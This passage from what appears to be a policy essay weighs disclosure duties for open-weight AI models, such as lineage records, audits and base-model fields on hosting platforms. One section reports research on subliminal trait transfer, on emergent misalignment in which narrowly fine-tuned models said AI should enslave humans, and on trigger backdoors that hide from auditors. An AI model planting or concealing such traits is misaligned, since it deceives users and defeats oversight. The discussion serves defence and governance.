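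The same thing happened with a teacher that the researchers had trained to misbehave. They also filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but students still picked up some of the teacher's harmful tendencies.

The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carried no hidden message in the ordinary sense. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. When two networks start from the same weights, a small training step that makes one imitate the other's output on any subject also moves its weights towards the other's. The imitating network can therefore pick up traits unrelated to the output it copied.

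The experiments were artificial, since one teacher wrote all the data for each student, whereas real fine-tuning sets usually mix many sources. The results are still a good reason to record which model generated the data. Suppose Corley used Birch-Legal, another derivative of Alder-8B, to write its 20,000 insurance documents. If Birch-Legal had a hidden bias, Corley-Claims might acquire it, even though Corley copied none of Birch-Legal's weights. An auditor could read all 20,000 documents without detecting the bias, because each one would be a sensible account of an insurance claim.

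If a record named Birch-Legal, its version and its base model, readers could see that the two models are related and that the risk is real. This risk would be much smaller if the models came from unrelated families.

Zingg and colleagues point out that even the developer of a fully open model may not know what biases its data-generating models have, in which case it can't disclose them.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

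In their case against the EU's one-third rule, Hacker and Holweg cite an effect that Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to coding, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or disturbing answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o never did so on those questions. The effect was also strong in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model.

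A programmer who read the examples could have spotted the security holes and predicted that the model would write insecure code, but little in the data suggested that it would become hostile towards people.

The broad misbehaviour also depended on small details of the data. It did not appear when the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A data summary that listed "6,000 examples of insecure code" would fit both datasets, though only the original caused the misbehaviour. Another version of the model wrote insecure code and misbehaved more broadly only when a trigger was present, so someone who tested it without knowing the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

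### What auditors can find once they have a lead

Published data becomes much more useful once someone suspects a particular trigger. If a customer notices that Alder-8B writes nonsense after an odd phrase, for example, anyone can search the corpus for that phrase, find the documents that contain it and see which dataset they came from.

Searching the training data for a phrase doesn't help with a trait the model learned from lists of numbers, but checkpoints might. Gensyn saved about 810 of them for Open-1B. An auditor who knows how to test for the unwanted behaviour could test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. About ten tests would narrow down when the behaviour appeared to within 100 training steps. This works best if the behaviour appears suddenly, and may fail if the model learned it gradually from documents scattered through the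 run.

Auditors who have examples of a trigger can often work out the whole rule behind it. Kaneko proves that an attacker who plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples can't protect it cryptographically. Training must learn the attacker's rule from those examples to install the backdoor, so a defender with as many examples can learn the rule the same way.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 poisoned triggers in each case. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

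| What sets off the backdoor | Attacker's accuracy in installing the rule | Defender's accuracy in reconstructing it |
|---|---|---|
| The number in one secret position of a list | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret calculation on the whole list | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| A type of sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| A writing style | 79% | 80% |
| A statistical pattern in the choice of words | 90% | 88% |

The attacker and the defender succeeded or failed together. This is encouraging, but the defender needs examples of the trigger, and getting them is usually the hard part. Kaneko also tried an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers without being given examples. It found good enough examples when the trigger consisted of one or two strings of text. More complicated triggers required more examples, and with ten strings most attempts failed. The theorem is about reconstructing a rule,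 so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor.

With a fully open model, the published data already includes the attacker's examples. Auditors could reconstruct the rule from those examples, but they don't know which documents contain them.

Other detectors look for signs of poisoning in a model's answers or weights. Zingg and colleagues report that both approaches have worked but often miss poisoning without a trigger, such as a constant slight preference for a sponsor's products. Researchers have shown in theory that a wrapper around a model can neutralise some poisoning without detecting it, but whoever runs an open-weight model would have to choose to use the wrapper.

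Once someone finds a backdoor or any other fault, lineage records show which derivatives to test. Records of which model generated the training data add to that list, because a trait in Birch-Legal could affect any related model trained on its output.

### Which of the five claims this undercuts

A backdoor does not make claims about a model's identity or lineage false. But subliminal learning means a list of parent models can leave out a model that shaped the released one.

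Process claims survive too, provided that the proof covers the random numbers as well as the data and code.

Hidden behaviour most weakens claims about how a model will behave. Neither Larkfield's refusal rate nor rerunning the training supports the claim that the model will behave the same way on prompts nobody has tried.

Further training may also remove a backdoor only slowly or not at all, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that signature-based backdoors can survive it. Corley might also fine-tune on a narrow set of flawed examples, or on text from a related model with a hidden trait, and get behaviour it would not have expected from Larkfield's tests or its own data.

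## How a disclosure duty could be designed

Even complete disclosure can leave hidden behaviour undiscovered, so no disclosure duty could guarantee that a model is safe. A duty could still be worthwhile if it gave people facts they need and can't otherwise get. Suppose a legislature required everyone who publishes a model's weights to state what the model derives from, how they trained it and how they tested it. The case for such a law has five premises:

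1. Users and authorities need facts about a model that they can't get from its weights.
2. The developer has those facts.
3. Stating them costs the developer little.
4. Someone can detect or punish false statements.
5. The duty reaches the developers who matter.

The premises hold for some facts and some developers but not for others, so much depends on the design.

### What people can't learn from the weights

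The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* points out that anyone, including government evaluators, can examine and test open weights. Defenders of open release therefore doubt that anyone needs a written account as well. This is a good argument against banning open models, which is what the article is about, and testing can answer most questions about a model's ordinary behaviour.

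Comparing weights can't show whether one model was distilled from another, because distillation doesn't copy any weights. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's closed model Fable to build Kimi K3, which a Moonshot executive had denied the day before. Moonshot published K3's weights five days after the accusation, but comparing them with Fable's can't settle the dispute. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* expects any legal claim to depend on access logs, payment records and the history of the training data. It advises companies to ask suppliers where their weights came from, since a model built on stolen outputs could expose its users to claims too.

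Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, describe a "hidden heritage problem" in safety training. If a model card doesn't disclose that another model wrote or scored the training examples, a downstream developer can't tell where the model's refusal behavior came from.

### What developers know and what it costs to say it

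Developers don't always know the facts they would have to disclose. The Apertus team found only after a training run that part of its data was missing, and Rio de Janeiro's city government says it published the wrong file. If a law accepted "unknown" as an answer, developers could avoid awkward questions by keeping poor records. A better rule would require them to disclose a few facts that training software can log, such as the hash of every base model and the names of the datasets and of any models that generated data. A developer that knew about the duty in advance would have little excuse for not having this information.

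The objection that disclosure takes too much work is strongest for volunteers. If each of the 1.86 million models in the Hugging Face study needed 15 minutes of paperwork, the total would be 465,000 hours, or more than 230 years of full-time work. Students uploading experiments would do much of it, for models that hardly anyone downloads. Automatic logging can record lineage without this work, but safety tests and explanations of design choices take skilled people time. A sensible law would therefore require volunteers to disclose lineage but little more.

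David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to any new AI regulator. According to Fortune (2026), he calls the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicts long queues for approval and a handicap against China, which won't adopt the same rules. Publishing a statement on the day of release creates no queue. The objection is stronger against reviews before release, but for a dangerous open-weight model a later review comes too late. A deadline for officials would limit the delay, and the voluntary American review allows them up to 30 days.

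A compulsory review could also be challenged in court. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

### Empty paperwork and false reassurance

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card and about 75% had safety-specific fields, so a law that only required a safety section would change little. Many of the existing sections consist of disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no information on how the model was tested or under what conditions its safeguards failed.

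Vague disclosure can be worse than none if readers assume that anything on an official form has been officially checked. The duty should therefore require statements specific enough to be proved wrong, each marked with who has checked it. Larkfield would have to state that its model refused 98% of a published set of prompts, name the judge and temperature used, and say that nobody outside the company had repeated the test. A customer could still give the figure too much weight, but would have been warned.

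Penalties can deter false claims about a base model or a published test, because outsiders can check those claims. They are a weak deterrent to false claims about the training process unless the law also gives someone access to the developer's records.

### Developers outside the law's reach

Many of the best open-weight models come from China, and some uploaders don't give their real names. Someone who removes a model's safety training to plan an attack will file an inaccurate form or none.

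The EU already applies its duties to foreign companies that put models on its market, and a company like Moonshot has customers there to lose. Anonymous uploaders have less to lose, but most of them still rely on a few hosting platforms. Whether the remaining gap is serious depends on the law's purpose. If the purpose is to inform people who build on models, a duty can reach enough developers to be useful, because most of the relevant ones want customers to trust them. If it is to stop deliberate misuse, the argument fails because the relevant people are the least likely to comply.

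### Five designs compared

| Design | Claims it supports | Who bears the cost | If the developer doesn't cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Lineage and process, on the developer's word; behaviour, if it includes repeatable tests | The developer, and readers who have to interpret it | A regulator can fine a company within its reach; outsiders can spot a missing summary but rarely a false one |
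| Confidential file for regulators | Process and behaviour in detail; durability, if it covers tests on altered versions | The developer, and taxpayers who fund expert staff | The regulator can demand the file, fine the company or order a withdrawal, but copies remain |
| Signed lineage record | Identity, firmly; lineage, as a statement that others can partly test | Mostly hosting platforms and makers of training software | A platform can refuse the upload or mark the origin as unstated; weight tests may reveal the parent |
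| Independent audit | Process and behaviour; durability against the attacks that auditors try | Usually the developer; hundreds of thousands of dollars at a leading company | Auditors can test the weights, as anyone can, but learn little about the training |
| Verifiable training | Identity, lineage and process, for the stages that someone replays | The developer, whose pretraining may take five times as long, and the auditors | Nobody can produce the proof afterwards |

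The signed lineage record offers the most benefit for the burden it imposes, and it is the only design that still works reasonably well when a developer refuses to take part, because the platform hosting the files can examine them itself. But it supports the claims that matter least to someone worried about dangerous behaviour. To check claims about that behaviour, officials or auditors need access to the developer's tests and training records.

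*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, shows how confidential files and audits could work together. Leading developers would publish safety frameworks that meet federal standards and choose accredited private verifiers to check them. The government would also assign auditors of its own choosing, which matters because a verifier that depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The government would receive confidential filings, publish an annual report of combined results, and order an examination when it had cause.

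DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, describes a plan under which developers would report how far they have automated their own AI research, every quarter and after any major change. The article connects the proposal to a federal task force that is working out the government's relationship with developers. The same filings could include an account of safety training.

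A shortage of qualified auditors is the main practical obstacle. In June, OpenAI proposed a federal framework in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected in a marked-up copy that the plan's severe-risk tests, comparable transparency reports and outside audits rely on methods that don't exist yet. There is also no certified profession of assessors to apply them. A law that required audits immediately would probably lead to superficial ones. The law could instead start by requiring a confidential file, which officials would keep until someone can check it properly.

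### What the main participants propose

Much of the debate in 2026 has been about which models people may release and use, and less about what developers should have to disclose. Chae and colleagues, by contrast, want every open-weight model to come with a "safety card" that names the models that influenced it, describes its safety training and reports how it behaved in tests. They would apply a minimum standard to every developer, however popular its models, alongside standard acceptable-use policies and licences written for AI models.

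#### Release in proportion to evidence

In a proposal for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter release conditions for more capable models. Most models could remain fully open. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, much as researchers apply for genetic data from UK Biobank. Other people might use it in a closed test environment without getting the weights. If no arrangement were safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

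The think tank wants government safety institutes to develop the thresholds and test methods, which each developer currently chooses for itself. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out that OpenAI tested an altered gpt-oss before release, while DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

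This approach gives developers a strong reason to disclose, because they would need evidence to get permission. It also depends on every vetted user keeping the weights secure, since one leak would turn a restricted release into an open one. In some cases, it supports publishing less. Özcan and colleagues warn that releasing training data and code along with the weights can make a model easier to retrain for misuse.

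The OECD advises governments to ask what risks and benefits an open release adds compared with keeping the model closed, or with existing tools such as search engines, but it doesn't recommend a single rule. A disclosure based on this advice would have to name the alternatives the developer used for comparison. The OECD also warns that a series of such comparisons can slowly raise tolerance for harm, so regulators would need a fixed standard as well.

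#### Compulsory testing

Mark MacCarthy wants Congress to make the American review permanent and compulsory, extend it to open-weight models, and ban those that fail. MacCarthy would require both foreign and American developers to comply in order to sell in the US, and expects this to give the US more leverage in safety talks with China.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also supports mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei opposes banning open weights as a category and thinks testing should determine whether they pose more risk. Testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

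Both proposals would produce better evidence about behaviour than any written summary. They would provide little evidence about lineage or process unless the tester also asked for training records, and the public would learn only what the tester published.

#### The defence of open release

The industry replied with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It started with 25 signatories on 24 July, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 by early August. The signatories ask the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. They argue that open weights let many teams find and fix weaknesses, whereas closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

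ComplexDiscovery notes that many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, and Meta and Mistral publish weights. Amodei, whose company sells access to closed models, has the opposite interest. He doubts that openness necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, particularly in biology, where delivering a vaccine takes far longer than making a virus might.

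The letter takes no position on a duty to document models. It admits that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", which is a good argument for lineage records. It also defends distillation as a normal technique. Developers who agree should have little objection to naming the models whose outputs they trained on, at least where they had permission.

#### Controls at other points

Others would place responsibility on companies that run models for customers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) takes this view and would drop export controls that don't achieve their aims. A hosting company can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, which the original developer can't do. This approach wouldn't reach people who run the weights on their own machines.

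Export controls work better on chips and closed services than on published files. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No one could do the same with a published model. Khawam argues that controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

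Export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads one. Just Security says this would destroy the core of open access while doing little about domestic misuse, and it prefers decisions model by model. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that chip controls reduce the computing available to Chinese companies but notes that DeepSeek still built highly competitive open-weight models. Neither kind of control replaces disclosure, because a customer can't learn a model's origin from an export licence.

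### Compute, capability or reach

Any duty more demanding than a lineage record needs a threshold, or it will fall on volunteers.

| Threshold | When the developer knows it applies | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Capable models that needed little computing, and nearly all derivatives |
| Capability | After testing | Abilities that the testers failed to bring out |
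| Reach | Often months after release | New models, and copies spread across many accounts |

A compute threshold is the easiest to administer, because a developer can calculate compute from a training plan. But compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Amodei describes distillation as a way to build much better models than a company's chips would ordinarily allow, and Chatham House attributes a growing share of progress to more efficient methods. ComplexDiscovery reports that the European Commission has said its threshold of 10²⁵ operations is under review.

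A capability threshold targets the danger more directly, but developers and officials have to agree on tests. If the tests are secret, a developer can't predict which rules it will face. The American review, for example, uses a classified benchmark, and in October it was still unclear which models its framework covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Publishing the tests would make the rules more predictable but the tests easier to train for, so a mix of public criteria and private test questions seems best.

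Reach, meaning how many people use or build on a model, deserves more attention than it gets, because a fault in a mediocre but popular model can spread to thousands of products. Popularity also doesn't seem to improve documentation, since Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and how much governance information its model card contains.

A reach threshold can trigger disclosure too late or not at all. If the threshold is 100,000 downloads a month and Larkfield-Chat passes it in its fourth month, many customers will already have built products on the model. If ten accounts republish the model and each copy gets 20,000 downloads a month, no copy reaches the threshold, although their total is twice the threshold. A platform could use hashes to add up downloads of identical files, but to include compressed or fine-tuned copies, it would also need a record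 of each copy's base model.

A fourth option is to set the threshold by developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends this because a system's abilities come from the model, the software around it and the computing it uses. This makes sense for a company that runs all three, but less so for open-weight models, because other people supply the software and computing, and a little-known start-up may publish a very capable model.

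Different duties can use different thresholds. Capability is the best trigger for requiring a confidential file on dangerous abilities, perhaps with compute as an early warning. Reach is a reasonable trigger for requiring a fuller public summary. The duty to provide a lineage record should have no threshold, because a model without a record leaves a gap in the lineage of every model derived from it.

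### A base-model field on hosting platforms

Hugging Face already has an optional field for naming a model's base model. A law could require large platforms to make such a field compulsory. The uploader would name every base model and give the hash of its files, state that the model was trained from scratch, or answer "unknown". The form would also need to let uploaders list all the parents of a merged model and any models that generated training data.

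The platform could then test the answer, since it usually holds the files of both the new model and its likely parents. Suppose it compared each upload with the 1,000 most popular base models, using a weight test that wrongly matches unrelated models once in a billion comparisons. It would expect one false match per million uploads. Related models of the same architecture can score far below that one-in-a-billion cut-off, so the platform would catch many careless omissions. The test might still miss disguised weights or a merge with an obscure second parent. Rio 3.5 Open would probably have matched Qwen, its declared parent, but nobody would have noticed its second parent, Nex-AGI's model, without comparing the two.

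A workable duty would require the platform to ask the question, display the answer, run a reasonable check and give other developers a way to dispute the result. The platform shouldn't have to guarantee that the answers are true. *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with laws on labelling AI-generated content, where the maker of an open model and the host of a modified version may be different parties, and some bills impose requirements so broad that nobody could meet them as written.

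Uploaders could avoid the duty by moving to a site that doesn't require disclosure. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes on banning models, says that published weights spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy replies that platforms such as Hugging Face and the big cloud companies are within the law's reach, and that ordinary companies won't go to hidden sites for a banned model. This reply is stronger for disclosure than for a ban, because a determined attacker can get around a ban with one copy from anywhere, while a company that cares about a model's origin will prefer a platform that records it.

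Harsh penalties for models of certain origins could make the lineage field unreliable. Lawfare reported in September that the Trump administration was considering an order to make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Under such an order, an American who had fine-tuned Kimi or Qwen would have a strong reason to name a different parent model or none. Developers will report lineage more honestly if a true answer leads at worst to a licence condition or a warning about a fault.

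The field would also not cover models that companies offer only as a service. Cursor could have omitted Kimi from its announcement without breaking any rule for upload platforms. To cover such cases, the law would have to require companies to name the base model behind a service.

### Saying which earlier documentation still applies

A law could also require each release to state which earlier descriptions still apply, as Islam and Zaman suggest. In their comparisons, 23 of the 38 lost disclosure points concerned data processing or computing. A sentence such as "we used the same filters as in version 1" could have prevented some of the data processing losses, but not the computing losses, because each training run has its own computing figures.

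The idea is even more useful for derivatives, where the earlier documents belong to someone else. For Corley-Claims, an honest statement would include the following:

| Earlier documentation | Does it still apply to Corley-Claims? |
|---|---|
| Alder-8B's summary of its pretraining data | Yes, for that stage of training |
| Larkfield's list of safety-training examples | Yes, as history; the effect may have changed |
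| Larkfield's 98% refusal rate | No |
| Corley's own 93% refusal rate | No; Corley trained the model again after the test |
| A warning about insecure code from Alder-8B | Unknown until Corley tests for it |

The law should treat training accounts and test results differently. An accurate account of how someone trained a base model stays accurate whatever happens to its derivatives, so later releases need only include a link and a hash. A test result should lapse as soon as anyone changes the weights, unless the person who changed them repeats the test or shows why the result still holds.

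Without that default, developers could write "unchanged" beside every item and keep reporting an old safety score after each round of fine-tuning. Under the default, Corley could publish its model without paying for new safety tests, but it would have to leave the refusal rate blank. The statement would also have to name the exact file it covers, since models released together can differ in their safety training, as the two Apertus 1.5 models do.
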